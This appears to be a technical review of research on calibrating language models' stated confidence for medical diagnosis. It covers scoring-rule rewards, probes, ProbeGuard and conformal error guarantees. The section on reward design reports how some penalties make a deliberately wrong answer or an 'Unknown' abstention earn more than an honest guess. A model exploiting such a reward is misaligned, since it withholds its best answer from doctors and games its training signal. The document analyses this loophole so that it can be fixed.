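*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that forecasts events. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The comparison favors the probe because researchers fitted it to graded answers but did not correct the stated confidence in the same way.

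But rescaling can't explain the gap in ranking. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-2B images with 19 kinds and levels of degradation. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%, even in poor light, where it got only 22% right. An internal confidence score for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, though each condition had only about 100 images. The gap is often smaller in text models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where the AUROC of stated confidence was close to chance.

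One proposed explanation is that stated confidence reflects how plausible the answer looks. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the internal state clearly showed when a computation was running on corrupted input, but stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer was plausible. If the same is true for medical questions, wrong diagnoses would often get high confidence scores because most of them are plausible. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence is better at predicting whether a model will submit an answer or abstain than whether the answer is right.

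Some of the measured gap may come from how the prompts are worded. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that most tests ask for confidence in only one way, although the wording affects the result.

A probe fit to common diseases could also fail on a new one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites a 2024 study in which probes generalized poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues found a similar result with questions from a different set.

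### Which causes are specific to novel cases

Misplaced familiarity and dominant textbook patterns would both make a model overconfident on novel cases in particular. If they are the cause, confidence should stay high when a novel case looks familiar and fall when it is obviously strange. This fits the results of *ConfidenceBench*, where the best models were somewhat underconfident on plainly unanswerable questions. One-off facts also concentrate errors in rare cases, but they don't make a model confident in its answers to those cases.

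Scoring that rewards guessing should lead models to answer too often when they are unsure. Preference tuning, rewards based only on correctness, and the weak link between internal signals and stated confidence can make confidence too high on any case. These three problems do the most harm on novel cases because accuracy is lower there.

A developer can measure general overconfidence on existing exam questions and reduce it by rescaling or retraining. Rescaling won't correct the model's confidence on a novel case it treats as familiar, because that case gets the same confidence score as a familiar one. To find this problem, the developer needs graded cases that look ordinary but have an unusual diagnosis.

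## Training a model to state its confidence

Most methods for training a model to state accurate confidence use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one.

### Why an accurate number costs least

The squared error in the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

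p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 30% or 90%, and 0.40 for stating 100%.

Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so training would push it to exaggerate its confidence.

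The developer doesn't need to know p. Each answer is graded only as right or wrong, but if the model gets 60% of similar cases right, its average penalty over those cases is lowest when it states 60% confidence.

### Why the penalty needs a reward for correctness

Used alone, the penalty can favor an answer that is certainly wrong over one that is probably right. When q is accurate, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model that diagnoses a broken toe in a patient with stomach pain and states 0% confidence therefore receives no penalty, while a model that diagnoses appendicitis and accurately states 60% receives an expected penalty of 0.24.

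Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. With an accurate q, the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. Appendicitis at 60% earns 0.36 on average, gastroenteritis at 40% earns 0.16, and the broken toe earns 0. The model does best by giving the likeliest answer and stating its real chance of being right.

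The test used Qwen2.5 7B and general-knowledge questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE 0.03 and AUROC 0.69. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement in ECE, which fell to 0.09 even without the analysis.

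The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, on similar questions with several rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with each reward.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
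| Correctness and squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then gets a higher expected reward for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than for an honest guess at 40%. The logarithmic penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, and an honest answer gets a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong one only when p is above about 65%.

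Some of these models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Abstaining this way would deprive a doctor of the model's best guess, and accuracy fell on easy questions too. The drop in accuracy is also hard to predict. Doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

A reward can favor accurate confidence and still penalize overstatement more than understatement. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives a model that states confidence q a score of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. With the squared penalty, either error lowers it by 0.04. Across their experiments, rewards that penalized overstatement more heavily generally produced less overconfident models.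 That would suit a hospital, where a confident error usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. But on one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easy ones was 33% with the logarithmic reward and 51% with the squared penalty.

### Training on questions about medical images

Another way to close the loophole is to keep the model's answers fixed and train only its confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Just how sure are you?* with two small open models that read images, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B. Each model received a medical image and a four-option question, then wrote a short rationale, an answer and a confidence score.

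The researchers trained the model on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, a collection that covers many kinds of medical images. They made four versions of each question by pairing either the original image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. To alter the options, they shuffled them and replaced the wrong ones with options from similar questions. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became its target confidence for that version. If it got eight of ten right with the original image and three of ten with the black one, the targets were 80% and 30%.

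The training objective has four parts:

- A squared penalty for the distance between stated confidence and the target.
- An anchor, which penalizes distance from 50%. The researchers added it because confidence otherwise collapsed toward the extremes.
- An alignment term, which makes differences in confidence between versions match differences in accuracy. In the example, confidence should fall by 50 points when the image goes black.
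- A term that penalizes changes in the probabilities of the words in the rationale and answer.

They tested the models on 3,000 other OmniMedVQA questions and on 2,000 questions from each of two collections not used in training, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA. PMC-VQA uses figures from medical papers, and MedXpertQA is much harder. Each cell shows the result before training, then after.

| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
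|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 70.5%, 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.219, 0.111 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.445, 0.243 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 23.8%, 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.617, 0.257 | 0.486, 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 58.7%, 66.0% | 0.381, 0.136 | 0.381, 0.143 | 0.567, 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 48.8%, 49.0% | 0.504, 0.058 | 0.503, 0.216 | 0.517, 0.703 |
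| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 19.8%, 19.4% | 0.790, 0.314 | 0.786, 0.278 | 0.501, 0.487 |

On OmniMedVQA, MedGemma's confidence score was nearly useless before training and very good afterward. If the trained model answered 1,000 of these questions and got 195 wrong, a doctor using a review threshold of 3 out of 10 would read 106 answers and find 97 of the errors. Before training, almost no answer had a confidence that low.

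MedGemma's ECE on these questions nevertheless got worse, and the anchor probably explains why. In MedGemma's training, the anchor had a weight of 0.8 and the squared penalty only 0.2. For a target a, their sum is

0.2(q − a)² + 0.8(q − 0.5)²

which is lowest at q = 0.2a + 0.4. A question that the model gets right every time in all four versions therefore pulls its confidence toward 60%, not 100%. The alignment term spreads the scores out where accuracy differs between versions, but the trained model was still underconfident, with an average confidence of about 64% and an accuracy of 80.5%. Rescaling should remove much of this gap.

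Both models also became more accurate on OmniMedVQA, by 7 and 10 points, although the objective was meant to preserve their answers. They may have learned something specific to this collection. Senoglu and colleagues leave open whether the gains in confidence would persist if accuracy stayed fixed.

The terms in the training objective had different effects. Removing the alignment term lowered MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 0.926 to 0.736, and removing the term that protects the answers lowered its accuracy on PMC-VQA from 46% to 31%.

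The researchers also compared their method with three others. Top-K Sampling and SteerConf combine the scores from several replies without training the model, while ConfTuner trains the model with a squared penalty on the original questions only. Averaged over the three test sets, MedGemma's AUROC was 0.693 with the new method and 0.603 with SteerConf, the next best. For Qwen2-VL, the new method barely beat ConfTuner (0.691 against 0.679), despite using four times as many training examples.

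### The narrow range where training starts

A good reward may have little effect if the model rarely states low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer mathematics problems ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high on wrong answers too.

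Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. A common form has the model answer each question several times and raises the probability of replies that earned more than the group's average reward. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem but states 90% in 98% of its replies and 30% in the other 2%. With eight replies per group, 85% of groups would contain no reply stating 30%, so they would provide no evidence that stating 30% earns more.

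The push toward a rare number is also weak on average. Wang and colleagues prove that its strength is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where πᵢ is how often the model states the number, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and ū is the average reward over all the numbers it states. In the example, the push toward 30% is 0.02 × (−0.21 + 0.563), or about 0.007. If the model stated 30% and 90% equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

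When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly moved its confidence among a few common values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The squared penalty in the medical image study is also an average over the numbers the model might state, so the same formula applies to it. This could be why confidence in that study collapsed toward the extremes until the researchers added an anchor.

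Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 60%, which equals the success rate.

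The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each target, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the chosen answers but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to repeat the mistakes.

They tried this with five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B. RLCR is Damani and colleagues' method. ReDoubt trains confidence after the model has learned to answer, and the other three train confidence and answering together. Each cell shows ECE and AUROC without the supervised round, then with it.

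| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145, 0.086 | 0.824, 0.863 | 0.312, 0.182 | 0.694, 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169, 0.143 | 0.811, 0.870 | 0.240, 0.189 | 0.699, 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200, 0.185 | 0.807, 0.856 | 0.241, 0.189 | 0.668, 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122, 0.104 | 0.782, 0.851 | 0.324, 0.173 | 0.681, 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281, 0.144 | 0.684, 0.797 | 0.480, 0.174 | 0.622, 0.630 |

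Every figure improved, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 in other subjects. The supervised round was not enough by itself, because outside mathematics it cut the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. None of the questions were medical, so a hospital's developers would have to check whether the same training works on clinical cases.

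### Learning to write a qualified diagnosis

A model can also learn to express confidence by imitating good examples, without any scoring rule. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained small models to write a diagnosis as a structured argument. Each model lists the evidence, ranks the possible diagnoses, defends the leading one and rules out the others. It then rates its confidence as low, medium or high, identifies missing information and gives a final diagnosis. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples, and language models selected the best ones.

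The training had three stages, each adding more of the argument. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen2.5 3B on the complete arguments in a single stage. Each copy then gave 250 answers, five for each of 50 cases.

| Training | Right at low confidence | Right at medium | Right at high | Wrong at high, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 28.5% of 82 | 33.4% of 101 | 35.2% of 67 | 17.4% |
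| Three stages | 14.3% of 111 | 43.8% of 96 | 82.2% of 43 | 3.1% |

The drop from 17.4% to 3.1% compares two trained models, not one model before and after training. Part of the drop comes from rating fewer answers high. If the one-stage model had rated only 43 answers high, with the same accuracy among them, its confident errors would have made up 11.1% of all answers. The remaining drop, from 11.1% to 3.1%, reflects a better choice of which answers to rate high.

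That is a large improvement, but 50 cases are too few to measure it well. The five answers to each case tend to be alike, and the 43 high-confidence answers could have come from as few as nine patients. The three-stage model gave high confidence to only 17% of its answers, so a doctor would still have to check most of its diagnoses.

### Whether the gain survives on unfamiliar cases

All these methods fit confidence to the training cases, so the results that matter most for novel cases come from other data. In the medical image study, how much of the improvement in ranking carried over depended on the test set. Senoglu and colleagues also trained MedGemma on PMC-VQA instead of OmniMedVQA, which allows a comparison in both directions:

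| Test set | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained on the other collection | AUROC, trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.628 | 0.728 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.660 |

About a third of the gain on OmniMedVQA carried over, as did most of the much smaller gain on PMC-VQA. On MedXpertQA, AUROC stayed close to 0.5 whichever collection the researchers used for training, so confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers.

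The large drops in ECE on unfamiliar questions are less impressive when compared with a constant confidence of 50%. Both models got nearly half the PMC-VQA questions right, so a constant 50% would have had an ECE of 0.04 or less, better than either trained model. On MedXpertQA, it would have had a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than both.

Still, MedGemma was less confident on harder questions, averaging about 64% on OmniMedVQA and at most 42% on MedXpertQA. If it recommended a diagnosis only when its confidence was at least 6 out of 10, its wrong recommendations on MedXpertQA would fall from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. Given the AUROC, it would probably withhold a similar share of its right answers. A hospital could use such scores to identify types of cases that are too hard for the model, but not the individual patients it had misdiagnosed.

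The best evidence from a different hospital comes from chest X-ray reports. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used a logarithmic penalty to train MedGemma 4B to write a report and then state its confidence in it. They applied the training only to the confidence number, so the model could not lower its penalty by writing a worse report. They scored each report's correctness from 0 to 1 by automatically comparing it with the radiologist's report.

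On X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the training data, ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.106. On a collection from Indiana that the model had not trained on, it fell from 0.310 to 0.034. This is good evidence that calibration can transfer between hospitals for the same kind of image. The evidence on ranking is weaker. Three raters checked 50 reports, and the model's confidence predicted whether they accepted every sentence in a report with an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.489 for the untrained model.

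A model's accuracy can drop sharply at a new hospital, and its confidence should then drop too. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) tested two chest X-ray models trained with reinforcement learning. Their scores fell by 61% and 30% when they were tested on a different collection of X-rays. The study did not measure whether the models' confidence would have signaled the drop.

Outside medicine, Damani and colleagues found that training a model to state its confidence improved calibration even on new question sets, though less than on the questions used in training. On six question sets absent from training, their model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its ECE on the questions it had trained on was 0.03. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

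Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, suggest leaving stated confidence out of the training, because rewarding it together with the answer can push it toward 0% or 100%. They train probes on a finished model's internal states, recorded just before and just after it answers. They report that the probes give better calibration and ranking than stated confidence, including on six medical image collections that neither the model nor the probes had trained on.

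None of these studies left a disease or specialty out of training to test the model's confidence on it. The medical tests used other collections of questions, images or reports, which may cover many of the same diseases. OmniMed-Jev, which returns probabilities for a list of options, had an even easier test, on images from the same sources as its training data. Zhan and colleagues tested their diagnostic models on outside cases, but measured only accuracy and reasoning quality on those cases.

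Training with a scoring rule does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence will be accurate for a new disease. As with rescaling, a case of a new disease that resembles a familiar one will get the same confidence as a familiar case. A developer could measure the size of this problem by removing every case of one disease from the training data, then checking how confident the model is on cases of that disease.

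## When all the repeated answers agree and are wrong

If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis eight times out of eight, its agreement score is 100%, the same as if all eight answers were correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measures how often this happens and introduces ProbeGuard, a system built to catch such errors.

The study started from an existing system that asks a model each multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 of the MedQA questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The table also includes MedMCQA, the medical part of the general exam collection MMLU-Pro, and the much harder MedXpertQA.

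| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among the unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

No agreement score can separate the 100 wrong MedQA answers from the 646 right ones, because all 746 have the highest possible score. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them.

Agreement still helps to identify wrong answers when it varies between questions. The error rate on MedQA rose from 13.4% on questions that the model settled in the first round to 58.2% on those it settled in the fourth. Wang and colleagues combined 34 measurements of how the answers changed between rounds into one score, which had an AUROC of 0.696 over all MedQA questions. Their baseline, agreement in the last round, had an AUROC of 0.512, but it is a weak baseline because the system stops as soon as all the answers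 agree. Agreement in the first round had an AUROC of 0.677, so following the later rounds added little.

### Larger models and second opinions

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because these errors by definition never vary in meaning, whereas some right answers do.

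Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons. It also reduced the number of errors, but repeating a question is less likely to expose those that remain.

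A different model may not share the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Models may share mistakes more often on difficult clinical cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 real cases, mostly orthopedic and nearly all with X-rays or scans. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. No system expressed doubt on any case it failed.

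The researchers picked these cases to be misleading, and some of the wrong options were answers the systems had already given in free text, which made it easier for the systems to choose the same wrong option. The figure of nine in 11 therefore doesn't estimate how often models share errors on ordinary patients. But a hospital would most want a second opinion on a misleading case, and on these cases another model would usually have repeated the error.

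### Checking whether the reasons agree

ProbeGuard adds two signals for unanimous answers. One comes from the explanation the model writes with each answer. Wang and colleagues expected a model to give the same reason each time if it has learned the correct answer, and a different reason each time if it has learned a mistake.

A program takes up to three concluding sentences from each explanation, looking for words such as "therefore" and "most likely". A small language model then estimates the probability e that one conclusion entails another, in both directions. Eight explanations form 28 pairs, and the score is

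average over all pairs of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ)

If the first conclusion entails the second with probability 0.9, but the second entails the first with probability 0.3, the pair scores 0.3. A high average means the conclusions support one another. Wang and colleagues call this score rationale semantic entropy, although it rises with agreement, whereas entropy falls.

The score is a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.587 on the unanimous MedQA answers and 0.613 on those from MMLU-Pro medicine. This may be partly because of which sentences the program extracts. In the paper's example, it extracts a sentence stating that option C is the most accurate description of what an antibody does. That sentence repeats the answer without giving a reason for it, so eight such sentences would agree even if the reasons behind them differed.

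A model can also learn a mistake together with its justification. In one of the paper's own cases, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in the hospital following a stroke. All eight answers wrongly named *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause, and all eight explanations relied on the assumption that the patient had caught the infection outside the hospital.

Different reasons for the same answer do not prove that the answer is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the clinical concepts they cited overlapped by less than 9% on average. The reasons will probably vary less when one model answers eight times than they did across six different models, but some variety seems normal.

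### Challenging the answer with opposing evidence

For the other signal, the system looks for evidence against the unanimous answer:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight passages from medical texts.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with these passages in the prompt. An instruction tells it to re-examine the answer but to change it only if the evidence warrants it.

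The keep rate is the share of the eight new answers that match the original one. For the stroke patient, one of the model's queries was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. With the retrieved passages, the model answered *Staphylococcus aureus* all eight times. This was correct and differed from the original answer, so the keep rate was zero.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as flipped if most of the new answers differed from it. Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro medicine and MedMCQA, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. A model might switch its answer just because it was challenged, so the researchers repeated the test on MedQA with parts of the prompt changed.

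| Instruction | Passages | Wrong answers flipped | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Opposing evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge the answer | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Opposing evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the passages therefore caused nearly all the flips. This is good evidence that the test measures more than a tendency to back down.

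However, checking only the flipped answers would catch few errors. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped, as did about 27 of the 646 right ones. A doctor who checked all of these roughly 41 answers would find 14 errors and miss the other 86. Automatically adopting the new answers would lower accuracy, because the system would lose about 27 right answers and gain at most 14.

ProbeGuard therefore uses the keep rate to rank answers. On MedQA, the keep rate had an AUROC of 0.642, and adding the score for the explanations raised this to a modest 0.685. The average log-probability of the tokens in the model's replies, which needs no searching or extra answers, did nearly as well on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.680. Combining all three signals raised the AUROC to 0.730, so the keep rate and explanation score add information beyond the log-probability.

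The problem with log-probability is that a high value sometimes predicts a wrong answer. Over all MedQA questions, including those without a unanimous answer, its AUROC was 0.400, worse than guessing. In Althoubi's experiments, a high log-probability for the answer predicted that Qwen3-8B was right when reasoning was off and wrong when it was on. A hospital would have to use graded cases from its own system to check whether a high value predicts right or wrong answers.

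The keep rate also needs checking for each model. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers far more readily than Qwen3-8B, including 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. The search and the extra answers add a median of 114 seconds per question to the original 72.

For a novel case, the test depends on whether the medical texts contain anything that contradicts the answer. Plenty of texts describe hospital-acquired pneumonia, and the model had overlooked that the patient was already in the hospital. The same search could help with other known diseases that depart from the textbook pattern. For a disease that nobody has described yet, the search would probably find nothing against the familiar diagnosis, so it would not expose the error.

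### How a threshold gets a guarantee

Even with an imperfect score, a hospital can limit errors by letting the model answer only when the score is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model then answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. However, a 9% error rate on one set of graded cases may be due to luck, and the same threshold could produce more errors on the next set.

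Conformal methods use graded cases to set limits that also apply to new ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that these limits can hold however good or bad the model is. In basic conformal prediction, the model gives a list of possible diagnoses. An evaluator records the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis in each graded case, then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis that reaches the cut-off, and about 90% of such lists will contain the right one, though a poor model's lists will be long.

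ProbeGuard gives one answer or none, so it uses a related method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The evaluator lists candidate thresholds in advance. For each threshold, the evaluator assumes the true error rate among answered cases is above the target, then tests whether the graded cases contradict that assumption.

Suppose the target is 15%, and at one threshold the model answers 300 graded questions and gets 27 wrong. At a true error rate of 15%, one would expect 45 errors. The chance of 27 or fewer is

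P(Binomial(300, 0.15) ≤ 27) ≈ 0.0014

That would be convincing if this were the only threshold. But an evaluator who tries many thresholds has many chances to be lucky. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted risk of a false guarantee by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues accept a risk of 5% and test 20 thresholds in each of two groups of questions, those with immediate agreement and those with later agreement. Each test must therefore give a probability of at most

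0.05 / 40 = 0.00125

The example narrowly fails, since 0.0014 is larger. With 26 errors the probability would be about 0.0007, and the threshold would pass. So to guarantee an error rate of at most 15% from 300 answers, the evaluator has to observe an error rate of 8.7% or less. Among the thresholds that pass, ProbeGuard uses the one that lets it answer the most questions. If none passes, it answers no questions in that group.

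### What ProbeGuard achieved

Wang and colleagues split the MedQA questions in half at random 50 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. With a target error rate of 15%, ProbeGuard answered an average of 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The error rate stayed within the target in every split. The answered questions made up about 32% of all MedQA questions.

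At these rates, the system would answer 413 of the 746 unanimous questions and get 37 wrong. It would withhold its answers to the other 333, which include 63 of the 100 errors. Withholding the same number at random would catch about 45 errors, so using the score catches about 18 more.

A 15% target is also easy to meet here because only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. With roughly 4,500 graded questions and the same error rate, the system could pass the binomial test while answering every unanimous question, without using any score. The score lets the system pass with far fewer graded questions and lowers the error rate among the answers it gives.

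An error rate of 15% would be unacceptable for most medical decisions, but stricter targets are much harder to meet. With a 10% target, no threshold passed until the researchers enlarged the calibration set, the graded questions used to choose the threshold. ProbeGuard then answered 22% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong.

For difficult questions, no score can avoid a great deal of abstention. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that a system must withhold when its error rate μ is above the target α:

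(μ − α) / (1 − α)

To reduce the error rate on the unanimous MedXpertQA answers from 79% to 15%, a system would have to withhold about 75% of them, even if its score ranked every right answer above every wrong one. That share is (0.79 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15).

The guarantee also applies to the average over a group of questions, not to each kind of patient within it. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, as were 19.1% of those that ProbeGuard gave, which is above the 15% target. In endocrinology the figure was 4.0%. These rates are rough because the two specialties had only 42 and 51 unanimous questions, but a limit on the average allows such differences. A hospital could set a separate threshold for emergency medicine if it had enough graded cases.

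### When new patients differ from the graded ones

The binomial test treats the graded cases and the future ones as random draws from the same population. A novel case breaks this assumption. Suppose a model makes errors in 9% of the cases it answers, and then a new disease spreads until one in five of those patients has it. If the model always mistakes the disease for flu and its score stays high, the error rate rises to

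0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 27%

The guarantee would not have been miscalculated, but it would apply to a population that no longer exists.

Even two sets of exam questions can differ too much to be calibrated together. When Wang and colleagues pooled the MedQA and MMLU-Pro medicine questions for calibration, no threshold passed at any target error rate. This failure is safe because the system then answers no questions. Using a threshold from one set on another is more dangerous because no test then shows that the threshold fails. Kotte tried this with open language models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, in settings where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. The system exceeded its target error rate in 14 of 16 transfers.

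The medical evidence on such shifts comes from image classifiers and conventional risk models rather than language models. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a classifier produced lists of possible diagnoses that were meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The lists included it for 90.4% of images like those used for calibration, but for 84.2% of images from other devices. A separate rule determined which cases the system could handle without a specialist. On images from other devices, the rule accepted 11.5% of cases instead of 32.4%, but the error rate among accepted cases still rose from about 2% to 7%.

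*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a far larger drop. Five models for detecting kidney disease included the right answer 80% to 98% of the time on patients from the Indian hospital that supplied their training data, but only 21% to 25% on patients from Boston. This was an extreme test, with 97 patients and Boston records that lacked seven of the 24 measurements.

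*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when the same diseases become more or less common. A change in the software can also break it. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight language models and found that changing the temperature, or storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory, could lower the share of lists that contained the right answer. A hospital would need to recalibrate after such a change, even if its patients were the same.

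Recalibrating on local cases can restore the guarantee, but it can also make the lists of possible diagnoses longer. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, one classifier's lists contained the right diagnosis for only 75% of eye scans from a new source. Recalibrating it with 10% of the new scans raised this to 95%. But the average list grew from 1.04 to 1.91 diagnoses, and the share of lists with a single diagnosis fell from 95% to 21%.

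### When withholding uncertain answers helps

Setting a higher threshold does not always make the remaining answers more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that it does so at every step only if, for any two confidence levels a < b,

accuracy between a and b ≤ accuracy at b and above

Raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases that score between a and b, so accuracy improves only if the model was right less often on those cases than on the ones that remain.

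Doku argues that this condition tends to hold when uncertainty comes from missing data and to fail when the world has changed. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, a conventional model assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways. It was right for 35% of all patients, 64% of those for whom its confidence was at least 0.4 (23% of patients), and 93% of those for whom it was at least 0.8 (3% of patients). Raising the threshold improved accuracy throughout, but the model reached the accuracy a hospital would want on very few cases.

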